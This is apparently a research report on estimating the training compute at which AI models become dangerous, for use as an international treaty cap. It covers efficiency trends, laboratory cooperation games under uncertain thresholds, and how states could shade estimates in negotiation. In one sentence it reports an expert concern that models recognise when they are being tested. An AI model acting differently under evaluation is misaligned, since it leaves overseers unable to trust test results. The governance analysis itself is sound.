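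The clause on what compute counts keeps distillation from making the estimate misleadingly low. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* explains that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on refining a smaller model. Distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, can reduce a model's own training compute far more. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for 3% of the teacher's training compute. If the panel counted only the student's compute, the estimate could fall more than thirtyfold without any saving in total compute. Counting the teacher's compute as well avoids this, although an inspector may not be able to tell which model's outputs a developer used.

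The sample finding leaves out compute used for failed experiments and other research. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute went to the final training runs of models it released. A cap on all research compute would therefore be about ten times stricter than a cap of the same size on final runs alone, so the treaty has to count the same compute as the panel does.

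A cautious government needs the percentiles most, because a likely range gives little information about the tail. Three distributions with the specimen's range can have very different 1% points. If the 17% of probability below the range is spread evenly over the next factor of ten down, the 1% point is about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. With the bell curve, it is 3.2 × 10^23. With a standard curve that has heavier tails (Student's t with three degrees of freedom), it is near 2 × 10^21. Governments that agreed on the range could still disagree about caps by a factor of more than 2,000.

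### How fast the estimate would go out of date

Bengio and colleagues cite a range of two to six times a year, which is roughly the 95% interval from a 2024 study of 231 language models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) restates the study's central rate as one at which the compute needed halves every 8.4 months. Ho reports that the interval widened to between 1.5 and 64 times a year when researchers recalculated it with updated data, so "two to six" probably understates the uncertainty.

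Later estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined many tests into one measure of capability and estimated how fast the training compute needed to reach a given level falls. According to Ho, its main result was a sixfold fall per year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) drew trend lines through the models from 2023 to 2025 that set a new low in compute for each capability level. The median line gave a 16-fold fall per year and a weighted average gave 60-fold. The post's overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Ho's best guess, counting refinement, is tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

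Suppose a panel reported every five years, compared with the eight years between the IPCC's last two assessments of climate sensitivity. The table shows how far the compute needed would fall in that time, and what would happen if a government set its cap at the specimen's 1% point and left it there.

| Gain in efficiency per year | Where the rate comes from | Fall in compute needed over five years | Risk under the cap after one year | Risk after five years |
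|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end in Bengio and colleagues | 32-fold | 1.7% | 9% |
| 3× | Their central rate | 243-fold | 2.2% | 23% |
| 6× | Their high end; *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 7,776-fold | 3.5% | 61% |
| 10× | Ho's best guess | 100,000-fold | 4.8% | 84% |
| 20× | MIRI | 3.2-million-fold | 7.2% | 98% |

A 10% risk that a government accepted would grow to 62% after five years at the central rate. This calculation treats the rate as known. If Ho's interval is right and a single rate holds throughout, uncertainty about the rate barely widens the distribution in the first year, but after five years it raises the standard deviation from 1.5 to about 3.1 orders of magnitude. This is a strong argument for issuing the finding yearly, with an expiry date.

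The rates in the bottom rows are hard to believe over five years. At 20-fold a year, a capability that needed 10^27 FLOP in 2026 would need about 3 × 10^20 in 2031, which one A100 chip could perform in less than two weeks. Nobody has shown that gains compound that far. MIRI also measures catch-up progress, which is the fall in compute needed to match a level that some model has already reached. Distillation speeds that up but cannot produce a capability that no model yet has. The slower rates are therefore the better guide until the first model crosses the danger point, and the faster rates are the better guide after that.

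A cap on the size of training runs might slow the efficiency gains that make the cap unsafe over time, if those gains come mainly from innovations that help more in larger runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that two such innovations could account for most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023. They are the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. According to Ho's summary of the experiments, the advantage of a modern transformer over an older design grew from 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16.

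Building a treaty on that hope would be unwise. The experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP and the argument extends them to 10^23, still far below the sizes a cap would cover. Ho also thinks much of the progress came from better training data, which developers can keep improving under a cap. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) more cautiously notes that compute and software improved together, so their effects cannot easily be separated in the historical record.

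### Which statements the evidence supports now

The table applies the IPCC's grades for evidence and agreement to what researchers know now. The grades are one reading of the sources, and a panel might set some of them one step higher or lower.

| Statement | Evidence | Agreement | What a panel could attach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP | Medium | High | High confidence |
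| The compute needed for a given capability falls each year | Robust | High | High confidence |
| It falls at least twofold a year | Medium | Medium | Medium confidence |
| It falls threefold a year | Medium | Low | Low confidence |
| Some models can complete a simulated attack on a corporate network | Medium | High | High confidence |
| The specimen's likely range | Limited | Low | The grades alone |
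| The specimen's 1% point | Limited | Low | The grades alone |

The statements that pass are useful to a treaty because they establish that the problem exists and that any fixed cap will become less safe, but they do not set a cap.

Part of the weakness is missing data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 14 companies on what they disclose. Only IBM and Writer revealed how much compute their final training runs used, and secrecy was worst among the developers that use the most compute. Outsiders have to estimate the rest. In a mid-2025 survey, Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and rated nine of the estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. The speculative group includes OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch AI's usual method of working back from test scores does not suit such models, because they also use extra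 compute when answering.

The method works reasonably well for other models. When Epoch AI tested it on models whose compute was known, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average and 4.6 in the worst case listed. An error of 2.2 is about a third of an order of magnitude, which is small beside a likely range almost three orders wide. Undisclosed compute is a serious problem for inspectors, but the panel will find it harder to determine how compute translates into a particular ability.

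Experts disagree about the method as well as the answer. Bengio and colleagues write that researchers disagree about how unpredictable sudden new abilities are, and can't yet tell whether better prediction methods will make them easier to forecast. Researchers also dispute how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient. One critic in the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* called its result an overestimate, but also thought threefold per year was too low. Ho reports an objection that one of his papers may have overstated the rate by up to nine times. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says his best guess might change for trivial reasons.

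A panel could try to fill the gap with a formal survey of experts, which the IPCC's rules allow. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 22 specialists who met to discuss such methods. They found that experts struggle to give informed judgements without earlier data to calibrate on, and that nobody has a principled way to combine test results, incident records and expert opinion. Their main objection to standard tests is that these show whether a capability exists, not how likely it is to cause harm. That matters less here, because the specimen covers only whether the capability exists. They also worry that models reach the top scores on tests or recognise when they are being tested, and both problems apply fully here.

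On a strict reading of the IPCC's rules, the specimen should not contain the word "likely". A panel could defensibly depart from the rules if it said so, because if it publishes no probabilities, negotiators will still choose a number, but with less information. The danger, as with the 2007 sea-level range, is that people will drop the words "low confidence".

### What a crossed threshold adds

OpenAI's announcement about Astra gives the panel a new kind of evidence. If a model has the capability, the minimum compute needed to produce it with the methods of that date is no more than the compute used to train that model. Astra's training compute is therefore an upper bound on danger-onset compute, but OpenAI has not published the figure.

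It is still possible to estimate a rough ceiling on the compute for a single run. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have disclosed the growth of its computing capacity over time, measured in electrical power. Epoch AI estimates that its capacity at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, so the whole fleet running at full capacity for 90 days would perform about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP. The fleet has presumably grown since, and no company would devote all of it to one run for three months.

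If the true figure were 10^27, the panel would discard the half of the specimen distribution above that point and rescale the rest. The 10% point would fall from 1.2 × 10^25 to 3.4 × 10^24, and the 1% point from 3.2 × 10^23 to 1.4 × 10^23. Both caps would tighten, but only by a factor of two to four, because a cautious cap depends on the lower end of the distribution and this finding removes the upper end. Proof that every model up to Grok 4 was harmless would have raised the same two caps by factors of about 70 and 1,600. Evidence that a large model is dangerous is easier to get than such proof, but it is much less informative about where to put the cap.

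Two things could weaken even that bound. First, a company may classify a model as dangerous because its tests could not rule the capability out, as several did with biological weapons in 2025. Such a classification doesn't show that the model has the capability. Second, companies define their thresholds differently. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could reach OpenAI's lower level, "High", without triggering Google DeepMind's threshold, which depends on expected harm and not on what the model can do. A panel would need the test results behind an announcement before treating it as a bound, even if the company reported honestly.

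The most useful follow-up would be to run the same tests on smaller models built with the same methods. If versions with a tenth and a hundredth of the compute both failed, the panel would have its first evidence about the lower tail. It would need that evidence quickly, because models whose weights anyone can download trailed the best closed ones in cyber capabilities by only six to seven months, according to an October 2026 report in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

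### Four ways to publish it

The IPCC publishes a consensus range for climate sensitivity, and governments know how to approve one. A range is short enough to quote in a treaty, and nobody can pick out a favourite expert from it. But a range alone leaves out the 1% point, and the pressure to agree tends to exclude the views of people who think danger begins early. Of the four forms, a consensus range is probably the easiest for governments to approve and the least useful to a cautious government.

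Publishing every expert's distribution would preserve that dissent. Suppose half the panel puts the median at 10^26 and half at 10^28, each with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. Their pooled distribution has a median of 10^27 and a spread close to the specimen's, so a reader would see one uncertain panel instead of two fairly confident camps, whose 1% points are 4.7 × 10^23 and 4.7 × 10^25. With the individual distributions, a government could see that the cap depends on which camp is right, and researchers would know which disagreement to work on. The drawbacks are that each delegation can cite the experts it prefers and that whoever selects the panel largely determines the answer.

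Conditional statements avoid some of this by separating what the panel knows from what it doesn't. On the specimen distribution, the chance that 10^24 FLOP will be enough by mid-2029 is 8% if efficiency improves twofold a year, 15% at threefold and 33% at sixfold. Experts who disagree about the rate could all endorse that statement. Forecasters already use such conditions. In the pilot study that Bengio and colleagues cite, superforecasters put the chance of a dramatic acceleration at 8%, but at 18% if AI outperforms people on month-long research projects. However, a delegation that wants a high cap will adopt whichever condition gives the lowest risk. Setting a cap requires a single risk estimate, so somebody still has to give each condition a probability.

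The last option is to report only on capabilities, with no compute number. The panel could state with high confidence what existing models can do and which tests they have passed. Such a finding would meet the IPCC's standard today and would not become outdated as algorithms improved. But negotiators would still be choosing 10^24 or 10^26 for their own reasons.

A capability finding would also come too late, because it can only describe models that already exist. Barnett points out that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that no state could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. He works for MIRI, which drafted the strictest of the proposed caps, but his argument doesn't depend on its number. It would be better to publish the capability finding as the agreed text, with the experts' individual distributions and the conditional figures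 beside it, clearly marked as low confidence, and to replace them every year.

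## Experiments on cooperation when the danger point is uncertain

An estimate as wide as the specimen might not help governments agree on a cap, even if they all accepted it. Economists have studied a similar problem for climate change, using laboratory games in which a group must avoid a danger point whose location is sometimes uncertain. Groups usually cooperated well when they knew the exact point and much less well when they knew only a wide range.

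### The threshold game

In a threshold public-goods game, each player receives money and decides how much to put into a common pot. If the pot reaches a target, everyone benefits, including players who gave nothing. In 2008 Milinski and colleagues adapted the game to climate change, so that missing the target put the money players had kept at risk. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* repeats part of the experiment and describes its rules. Six players each received €40 and could give €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. If the group raised €120, all of them kept what they had left. If it didn't, they lost that money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version.

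Half of the ten groups reached the target when the probability of loss was 90%, while groups generally failed at 50% and 10%. Expected payoffs explain much of the difference. A player who gives €20 to a successful group keeps €20 for certain. A player who gives nothing to a failing group keeps, on average, €4 if the probability of loss is 90%, €20 if it is 50% and €36 if it is 10%. Reaching the target therefore left players better off on average only in the 90% version.

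Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, blames the failures at 90% on the rule against communication and argues that a treaty would have prevented them. If all six players promise €20 each and one then withdraws, the other five do best to cut their joint contribution to €84, because the player who left will then find it just worthwhile to add the missing €36. That player ends up with €4 instead of €20, so nobody has a reason to withdraw.

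### How a range changes the game

Barrett's theory depends on the difference between a prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by not contributing, no matter what the others do, although everyone would be better off if all contributed. In a coordination game, each player wants to contribute as long as the others do, so the players only have to settle on the outcome they all prefer.

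A known danger point can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. If a group has given just enough to avoid catastrophe, a member who gives slightly less causes it. When the danger point could lie anywhere in a range, giving slightly less only makes catastrophe slightly more likely, and the saving may be worth the extra risk. Uncertainty about the size of the loss doesn't have this effect, because a player can plan on the average loss and still knows exactly where the danger point is.

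Barrett illustrates this with 20 identical countries that must together cut emissions by about 600 units. The table shows how large the loss to each country must be, in the model's units, to justify removing the risk entirely:

| Where the danger point lies | Loss that justifies it for the group | Loss at which each country would do its share if the others did |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 600 | 50 | 421 |
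| 590 to 610 | 55 | 590 |
| 550 to 650 | 78 | 3,150 |
| 500 to 700 | 150 | 6,800 |
| 450 to 750 | 263 | 10,950 |

If the loss falls between a row's two figures, the countries would all gain from removing the risk, but none has a selfish reason to do its share. With a range of 500 to 700, this holds for any loss from 150 to 6,800.

These figures come from Barrett's formulas for the best choice of the group and of a single country, and several differ from his published table. For the range from 590 to 610, the table lists 8,703 instead of 590, which makes even slight uncertainty look ruinous. His formula implies that the difficulty grows steadily as the range widens, and the later experiments agree with it.

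### Uncertain loss and uncertain threshold

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested the theory on groups of ten students. Each player had €11 to buy up to 20 poker chips for the group. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the rest cost €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member, whoever had bought it. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15 from a separate €20 fund. Before buying, each player proposed a total for the group and pledged an individual contribution, but neither was binding.

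In the basic version the threshold was 150 chips, or 15 per player. In the other three versions the players didn't know the size of the loss, the position of the threshold, or both. The uncertain threshold was equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips.

Players cooperated as much with an uncertain loss as with a known one, but much less when the threshold was uncertain. When the threshold was known, eight of the ten groups avoided the catastrophe, and the average group bought 151 chips. When it was uncertain, the average was 77. Only one group bought more than 100, and its 107 chips reduced its risk of catastrophe from 100% to 93%.

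This could not be predicted from the players' pledges. Players who faced an uncertain threshold pledged slightly more than the others (15.8 chips on average, compared with 14.7) but bought about half as many (7.7, compared with 15.1). When the threshold was known, 98% of players bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, compared with 18% when it was uncertain.

Once the group had bought 100 chips, each further chip cost €1 and reduced the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That reduction was worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also received the €0.05 that every chip paid to each player. The buyer's total return was therefore only €0.20, so no player had a selfish reason to buy more. But the ten players together gained €2 from each chip, so the group would have done best to buy all 200.

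### How narrow the range must be

The same arithmetic predicts when cooperation should return. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range W chips wide, a chip reduces the buyer's expected loss by €15/W. Buying the expensive chips is worthwhile if

15/W + 0.05 ≥ 1, or W ≤ 15.8

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with three new ranges, all centred on 150 chips. With the two versions from 2012, that made 100 students for each threshold:

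| Threshold (chips) | Width | Average group total | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | 153.5 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 20 | 117.4 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | 112.9 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation broke down as the range widened from 10 to 20 chips, as the formula predicts. In the 145–155 version, even the six groups that did not make themselves safe had a 30% to 80% chance of avoiding the catastrophe. In the 140–160 version, no group had any chance, and the best group bought 139 chips, one short of the bottom of the range.

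The theory was less accurate about how much players would give. It predicted that selfish players would buy nothing when the range of possible thresholds was wider than 15.8 chips, but the players in the experiment bought many of the cheap chips and some of the expensive ones. Even so, almost every group fell short of the lowest possible threshold.

### Unknown odds and a range that narrows

The players in these games knew the odds. *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2014) also tested groups that did not. As in the 2008 game, six players with €40 each played ten rounds. A group that missed the threshold lost 90% of its remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was €120. Others knew that it was equally likely to be any of 13 values from €0 to €240. For a third set of groups, a student in another room,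 who had not been told the purpose, divided 52 balls among the 13 values, and one ball was drawn at the end to set the threshold. Until then, neither the players nor the experimenters knew the odds.

Every group that knew the threshold reached it. The groups that faced a range did worse and contributed more erratically, and those that did not know the odds did worst. These results are the best experimental argument for an agreed distribution. A panel that publishes only its grades for evidence and agreement leaves each government to guess the odds, as the players had to when they did not know how the student had divided the balls.

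Cooperation was still difficult for groups that knew the odds, but they did better than the word "collapse" suggests. Such a group would do best by raising €100, which gives a 46% chance of reaching the threshold. Raising more would improve the odds, but not by enough to make up for the savings the players gave up. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) calculate in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* that these groups had about a 42% chance on average, close to that 46%. Purely selfish players would have raised at most €40.

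Hurlstone and colleagues also tested whether better information helps when it arrives late. They ran the game with 240 people at an Australian university. Three sets of groups started with a threshold anywhere between $0 and $240, and after the fifth round two of the sets learned unexpectedly that the range had narrowed:

| What the groups knew about the threshold | Average group total | Average chance of avoiding catastrophe |
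|---|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84–156 | $109 | 38% |
| Narrowed to $108–132 | $124 | 61% |

Narrowing the range to $108–132 clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. The chance of success also rose, from 42% to 61%, but this could be due to luck because there were only ten groups in each set. An average of $22 per player would have removed the risk, but only two of the ten groups raised that much. Players seem to have aimed for the middle of the range. A government that did the same with a compute estimate would set its cap at the median and accept a 50% risk of crossing the danger point.

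A wide range may still be better than none. Hurlstone and colleagues cite another experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, in which players contributed more when the threshold was uncertain than when there was no threshold. But Dannenberg and colleagues cite earlier games in which players drew from a shared stock of unknown size. The less certain players were about the stock's size, the more they overestimated it and the more they took. States given a wide range might likewise assume that danger begins near the top of that range.

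### What the width would mean in compute

The simplest way to apply these results to compute is to compare the top of each range with the bottom:

| Range in the experiment | Top divided by bottom | Width in orders of magnitude | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145–155 chips | 1.07 | 0.03 | Mostly held |
| 140–160 chips | 1.14 | 0.06 | Failed |
| 135–165 chips | 1.22 | 0.09 | Failed |
| $108–132 | 1.22 | 0.09 | Partly recovered |
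| $84–156 | 1.86 | 0.27 | Did not recover |
| 100–200 chips | 2.0 | 0.30 | Failed |

By this measure, a compute estimate could not sustain cooperation. The likely range in the specimen finding is almost three orders of magnitude wide, about a hundred times the width of the one range in which cooperation mostly held. Even if a panel narrowed its estimate to 0.03 orders of magnitude, efficiency gains of two to six times a year would move the danger point by that much within two to five weeks.

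However, the right measure is the width of the range in chips, not the ratio. Two of the ranges in the table have the same ratio, but players cooperated in only one of them. The formula for the dividing line also depends on the width and not on the threshold itself. If Barrett and Dannenberg had added 1,000 cheap chips to every player's account and 10,000 to every threshold, the ratios would have shrunk almost to 1, but the critical width would still have been 15.8 chips. Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that uncertainty may have to fall to between 10% and 30% of the threshold value. They reach this partly by describing the 145–155 range as 10% uncertainty, although it extends only about 3% either side of 150.

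Cooperation depends on how much a player saves by contributing less, compared with the loss from crossing the danger point. The same reasoning applies to compute, except that one state cannot offset another's training run by training smaller models. In the laboratory games, contributions add up, so a player who gives more can make up for one who gives less. Danger-onset compute concerns a single model, so the risk depends on the largest training run anywhere.

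Suppose that all states are at the bottom of the range and that danger is equally likely to begin at any point along it on a logarithmic scale. Let W be the width in orders of magnitude, L the loss that a state expects from catastrophe, and g what it would gain from training a model ten times larger. A tenfold increase adds 1/W to the probability of catastrophe, so fear alone will restrain the state if

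L/W > g, or W < L/g

How narrow the range must be therefore differs from state to state. A state that expects to lose 100 times what it would gain has reason to hold back even if the range is three orders of magnitude wide, but a state that expects to lose only twice what it would gain does not. A panel can estimate the width W, but the loss L and the gain g depend on a government's judgement of its own interests.

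A real estimate is also less helpful than this calculation assumes. Barrett notes that a range in which all values are equally likely is unusually favourable to cooperation, because it has a definite edge on which countries can agree. A bell curve has no edge, and the probability rises slowly in its lower tail, so the danger itself does less to deter states from breaking a more cautious cap. On the illustrative distribution, a state that trains a model ten times larger than a cap set at the 10% point raises the risk from 10% to 27%. With a cap at the 1% point, the same tenfold increase raises the risk from 1% to about 5%. The danger alone would deter the state from breaking the higher cap if it expected to lose about six times as much from crossing the danger point as it would gain from the larger model. For the lower cap, the expected loss would have to be about 26 times the gain.

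### How states differ from the students

In most of these games, the students had equal wealth and the catastrophe cost each of them the same, but states differ in both respects. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes a game in which players started with between €20 and €60 and shared the effort unfairly. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* found that poorer players contributed disproportionately in the same kind of game. Hurlstone and colleagues describe a game in which the software made three players pay heavily in the first three rounds and let the other three keep their money. The richer players still gave much less afterwards, but groups were far more likely to succeed if players could announce what they intended to give, because the richer ones could then promise to make up the difference.

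That remedy would not work as well for compute, because the states with the largest data centres would have to give up the most and nobody could do it for them. Their gain from breaking the cap would also depend on what their rivals did. A player in the laboratory saved the same €1 on a chip however many the others bought. A state that trained a much larger model would probably gain most if its rivals were keeping to the cap, because it would then have a clear lead.

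States may also doubt that the danger exists, whereas the students knew there was a threshold, and the experimenters drew its position at random in front of them or by computer. In the 2014 game, if a player thought there was only a 50% chance that missing the threshold would cost anything, their dividing line would fall from 15.8 chips to 7.9, and they should stop buying expensive chips even in the 145–155 version. The other nine players could cover the shortfall, but other states could not make up for one sceptical state with enough computing power to exceed the cap. Governments might also argue for a range that suited them, which no player could do.

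If fear of crossing the danger point doesn't get countries to cooperate, a treaty can add a penalty. Barrett and Dannenberg, like Hurlstone and colleagues, point to the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer and restricts trade in the controlled substances with countries outside it. The penalty can be for exceeding the cap, which everyone knows exactly, even though nobody knows where danger begins. In the game with a threshold between 100 and 200 chips, a fine of just over €0.80 for each chip withheld would have made even the expensive chips worth buying. For compute, the fine would have to exceed the part of the gain from a larger model that fear of catastrophe didn't already offset. A state that doubted the danger would need the largest fine and would have the least reason to sign a treaty that imposed it.

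## How states could shade the estimate in a cap negotiation

Every delegation would know the formula that converts the estimate into a compute cap, so a government that wants a particular cap could work out which estimate would produce it. It could then shade its estimate by reporting that figure instead of the one it believes.

### Four ways to move the same cap

Suppose a treaty sets its cap at the 1% point of the agreed distribution. On the illustrative distribution, that is 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP. A state that wants a higher cap can shade the centre of the estimate, its width, the definition of "dangerous" or the stated confidence:

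| What the state shades | Honest version | Shaded version | Rise in the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | Median of 10^27 | Median of 10^28 | 10-fold |
| Width | Standard deviation of 1.5 orders | 0.83 orders | About 37-fold |
| Definition | Success in 50% of attempts | Success in 80% | About 35-fold |
| Confidence | 95% sure that models up to Grok 4 are harmless | 99% sure | About 60-fold |

The width of the estimate is the hardest part to police, because a state can narrow it without moving the median from 10^27, and a narrower range looks like better science. Cutting the standard deviation from 1.5 to 0.83 orders of magnitude shrinks the likely range to between 1.6 × 10^26 and 6.1 × 10^27. It also raises the cap as much as lifting the tolerated risk from 1% to 10% would, because either change puts the cap about 1.9 orders of magnitude below the median (2.33 × 0.83 ≈ 1.28 × 1.5). A state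 that wanted a lower cap could widen the standard deviation to 2.0, which has the same effect as cutting the tolerated risk from 1% to 0.1%, and present this as humility.

A state can shade the definition without saying anything false about compute. A delegation could reasonably argue that an attack tool that fails half the time is not yet dangerous. If that argument were accepted, the cap would rise almost as far as if every government had accepted ten times the risk. The 35-fold figure is the rough one given earlier for software tasks.

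The confidence row starts from a higher cap because it assumes that testers have examined every model up to 5 × 10^26 FLOP and found nothing. If they are 99% sure of that result instead of 95%, the 1% point rises from 8.6 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^26, yet few readers would notice the difference between 95% and 99%. The IPCC uses confidence in another sense, as a grade, and its authors attach a likelihood only when that grade is high, so a delegation that gets the grade lowered can get the number taken out. A delegation that wants a high cap might then say that science has not shown any danger at small amounts of compute, and one that wants a low cap might ask for a bigger safety margin.

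Smaller changes than those in the table are probably more realistic. A delegation that argued for a median of 10^27.5 and a standard deviation of 1.2 would be well within the range of honest disagreement, and adopting those values would still raise the cap 16-fold.

### Why position in the race doesn't settle the direction

A state that leads in AI might report that danger begins at high compute, because it has the most to lose from a low cap. It would have nearly as strong a reason to report a low threshold if the treaty let countries keep the models they had already trained. A leader with a model trained on 5 × 10^26 FLOP would then have used about 1,600 times the compute allowed for new models under a cap of 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Rivals would need about four years to close that gap if algorithmic efficiency improved sixfold a year, or eleven if it doubled each year, and less time if they could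 copy the model by distillation. Requiring leaders to delete their larger models would remove the motive, but nobody could verify that they had done so.

A lagging state has a reason to report a low estimate, since a low cap binds the leader's training runs before its own. But its best outcome is a cap just above the largest run it could manage itself, and getting that cap can mean reporting a high estimate. If its largest run is 10^25 FLOP and the treaty caps at the 1% point, it has to report a median of about 10^28.5, some 30 times higher than it believes. If its largest run is only 10^23 FLOP, it would report about 10^26.5, which is lower than it believes.

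An observer can't tell from a state's place in the AI race whether it would shade its estimate up or down, or infer from a low estimate that the state is cautious.

### Five states that agree on the science

A worked example separates disagreement about risk from disagreement about danger. Suppose that five states all believe the illustrative distribution, that the treaty will cap at the 1% point, and that the states differ only in the risk they tolerate. Each reports the median that would yield its preferred cap:

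reported median (in powers of ten) = 27 + 1.5 × (z + 2.33)

Here z is the point on the standard bell curve for the state's own tolerated risk, as before.

| State | Tolerated risk | Preferred cap (FLOP) | Median it reports (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 10^22.4 | 10^25.9 |
| B | 1% | 10^23.5 | 10^27 |
| C | 5% | 10^24.5 | 10^28.0 |
| D | 10% | 10^25.1 | 10^28.6 |
| E | 10% | 10^25.1 | 10^28.6 |

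Only B reports what it believes. The middle report, C's, is ten times the figure that all five states privately believe, and the treaty would set its cap at about 3.4 × 10^24. The treaty would promise a 1% risk, but every party would know that the real risk was 5%. An outsider comparing the reports would think the states disagreed about the science by almost three orders of magnitude, and might fund research to settle a dispute that doesn't exist.

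### Averages and medians

If negotiators averaged the reports, a state would gain from exaggerating whenever the average differed from what it wanted. They might still prefer averaging, which seems fairer because every state counts. The average in the table is 10^27.6, closer to the common belief than the middle report is. But D wants an average of 10^28.6, and if the other four reported as above, it could get one by reporting 10^33.4. To bring the average back to its own preference, A would then need to report about 10^12.3, an amount of computation that a single A100 chip does in less than a hundredth of a second. The further apart the states' preferences are, the more extreme the reports become.

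Limits on what states may report don't prevent this. If the rules allowed only medians between 10^24 and 10^30, A and B would report the floor, the others would report the ceiling, and the average would be 10^27.6. Raising the ceiling to 10^32 would change the average to 10^28.0, so the parties could shift the estimate by arguing over the limits.

Taking the median of the reports means a state gains nothing by exaggerating. If D raises its report from 10^28.6 to 10^33, C's report is still in the middle, and if D went below C, it would move the result away from what it wants. *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) showed that this holds generally when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each voter has one favourite outcome and likes others less the further they lie from it on either side.

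In Moulin's model, each voter reports its peak, the outcome it likes best, and the rule gives it no reason to misreport. The theorem does not cover reports of what voters believe. The five states in the table are already reporting their peaks truthfully, and the median of their reports is the outcome the middle state wants. Taking that median is a good way to choose a cap but a bad way to find out where danger begins.

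Leading states may not have single-peaked preferences either. A leader might like a cap at the size of its own largest model, which stops rivals from overtaking it, or a cap so high that it never binds. It might dislike anything in between because rivals with more money could then overtake it. A state with two peaks may gain by misreporting even under the median rule.

Reporting a centre and a width together creates another difficulty, because a state's favourite centre can depend on the width. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) covers votes on several quantities at once, but only where preferences are separable, which means that a voter's favourite value of one quantity doesn't depend on the others. D's preferences aren't separable, since its favourite median is 10^28.6 when the reported standard deviation is 1.5,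 but would be 10^27, its honest belief, if the meeting had already narrowed the standard deviation to 0.83.

Part of this theory could still help a treaty. Jennings and colleagues discuss Moulin's "phantom voters", fixed ballots that a rule adds to the real ones without giving anyone a reason to misreport. Suppose the treaty added two ballots at 10^27, the median published by a scientific panel. The middle of the seven ballots would then be 10^27, and it would rise only if at least four of the five states voted for a higher figure. In effect, the panel's number would be the default, and states would need a large majority to change it. This only works if nobody has already shaded the panel's number.

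### Why honest reports would turn vague

The five states shared their information, but more often one government will know something the others don't, and they will have to decide how far to believe it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled an informed sender advising a receiver whose interests differ somewhat from the sender's. They found that the sender can't credibly report an exact value and in effect reports only which of several ranges it lies in. The ranges grow fewer and wider as the two parties' interests move apart. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in the proof that such outcomes exist and confirmed the theorem.

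Other states will discount an exact figure. If a state is known to want a cap ten times higher, the others will divide its figure by ten, so the state will multiply its estimate by a hundred, and the figure soon carries no information. If states report ranges instead, a state can exaggerate only by moving to the next range up, which may give it a higher cap than it wants.

In the simplest version the unknown is equally likely to lie anywhere on a scale from 0 to 1, and the sender wants the decision to be higher by a fixed amount b. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), which uses the model to test the honesty of language models, gives the largest number of distinct messages, rounding up:

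N = ⌈−1/2 + 1/2 × √(1 + 2/b)⌉

The lowest range has length (1 − 2bN(N − 1))/N, and each one above it is longer than the last by 4b.

Suppose that one state knows the median, and the others think it equally likely to fall anywhere on the six orders of magnitude between 10^24 and 10^30. The treaty will set the cap at the 1% point, and everybody accepts a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude. A state that tolerates 5% wants a cap 1.02 orders of magnitude higher than the treaty would set, so b is 1.02/6, or 0.17.

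| Risk the informed state tolerates | How much higher it wants the cap | What it can credibly report about the median |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | The same | The exact figure |
| 2% | 2.6 times | Below 2.3 × 10^24, between that and 2.3 × 10^26, or above |
| 5% | 10 times | Below 9 × 10^24, or above |
| 10% | 37 times | Nothing |

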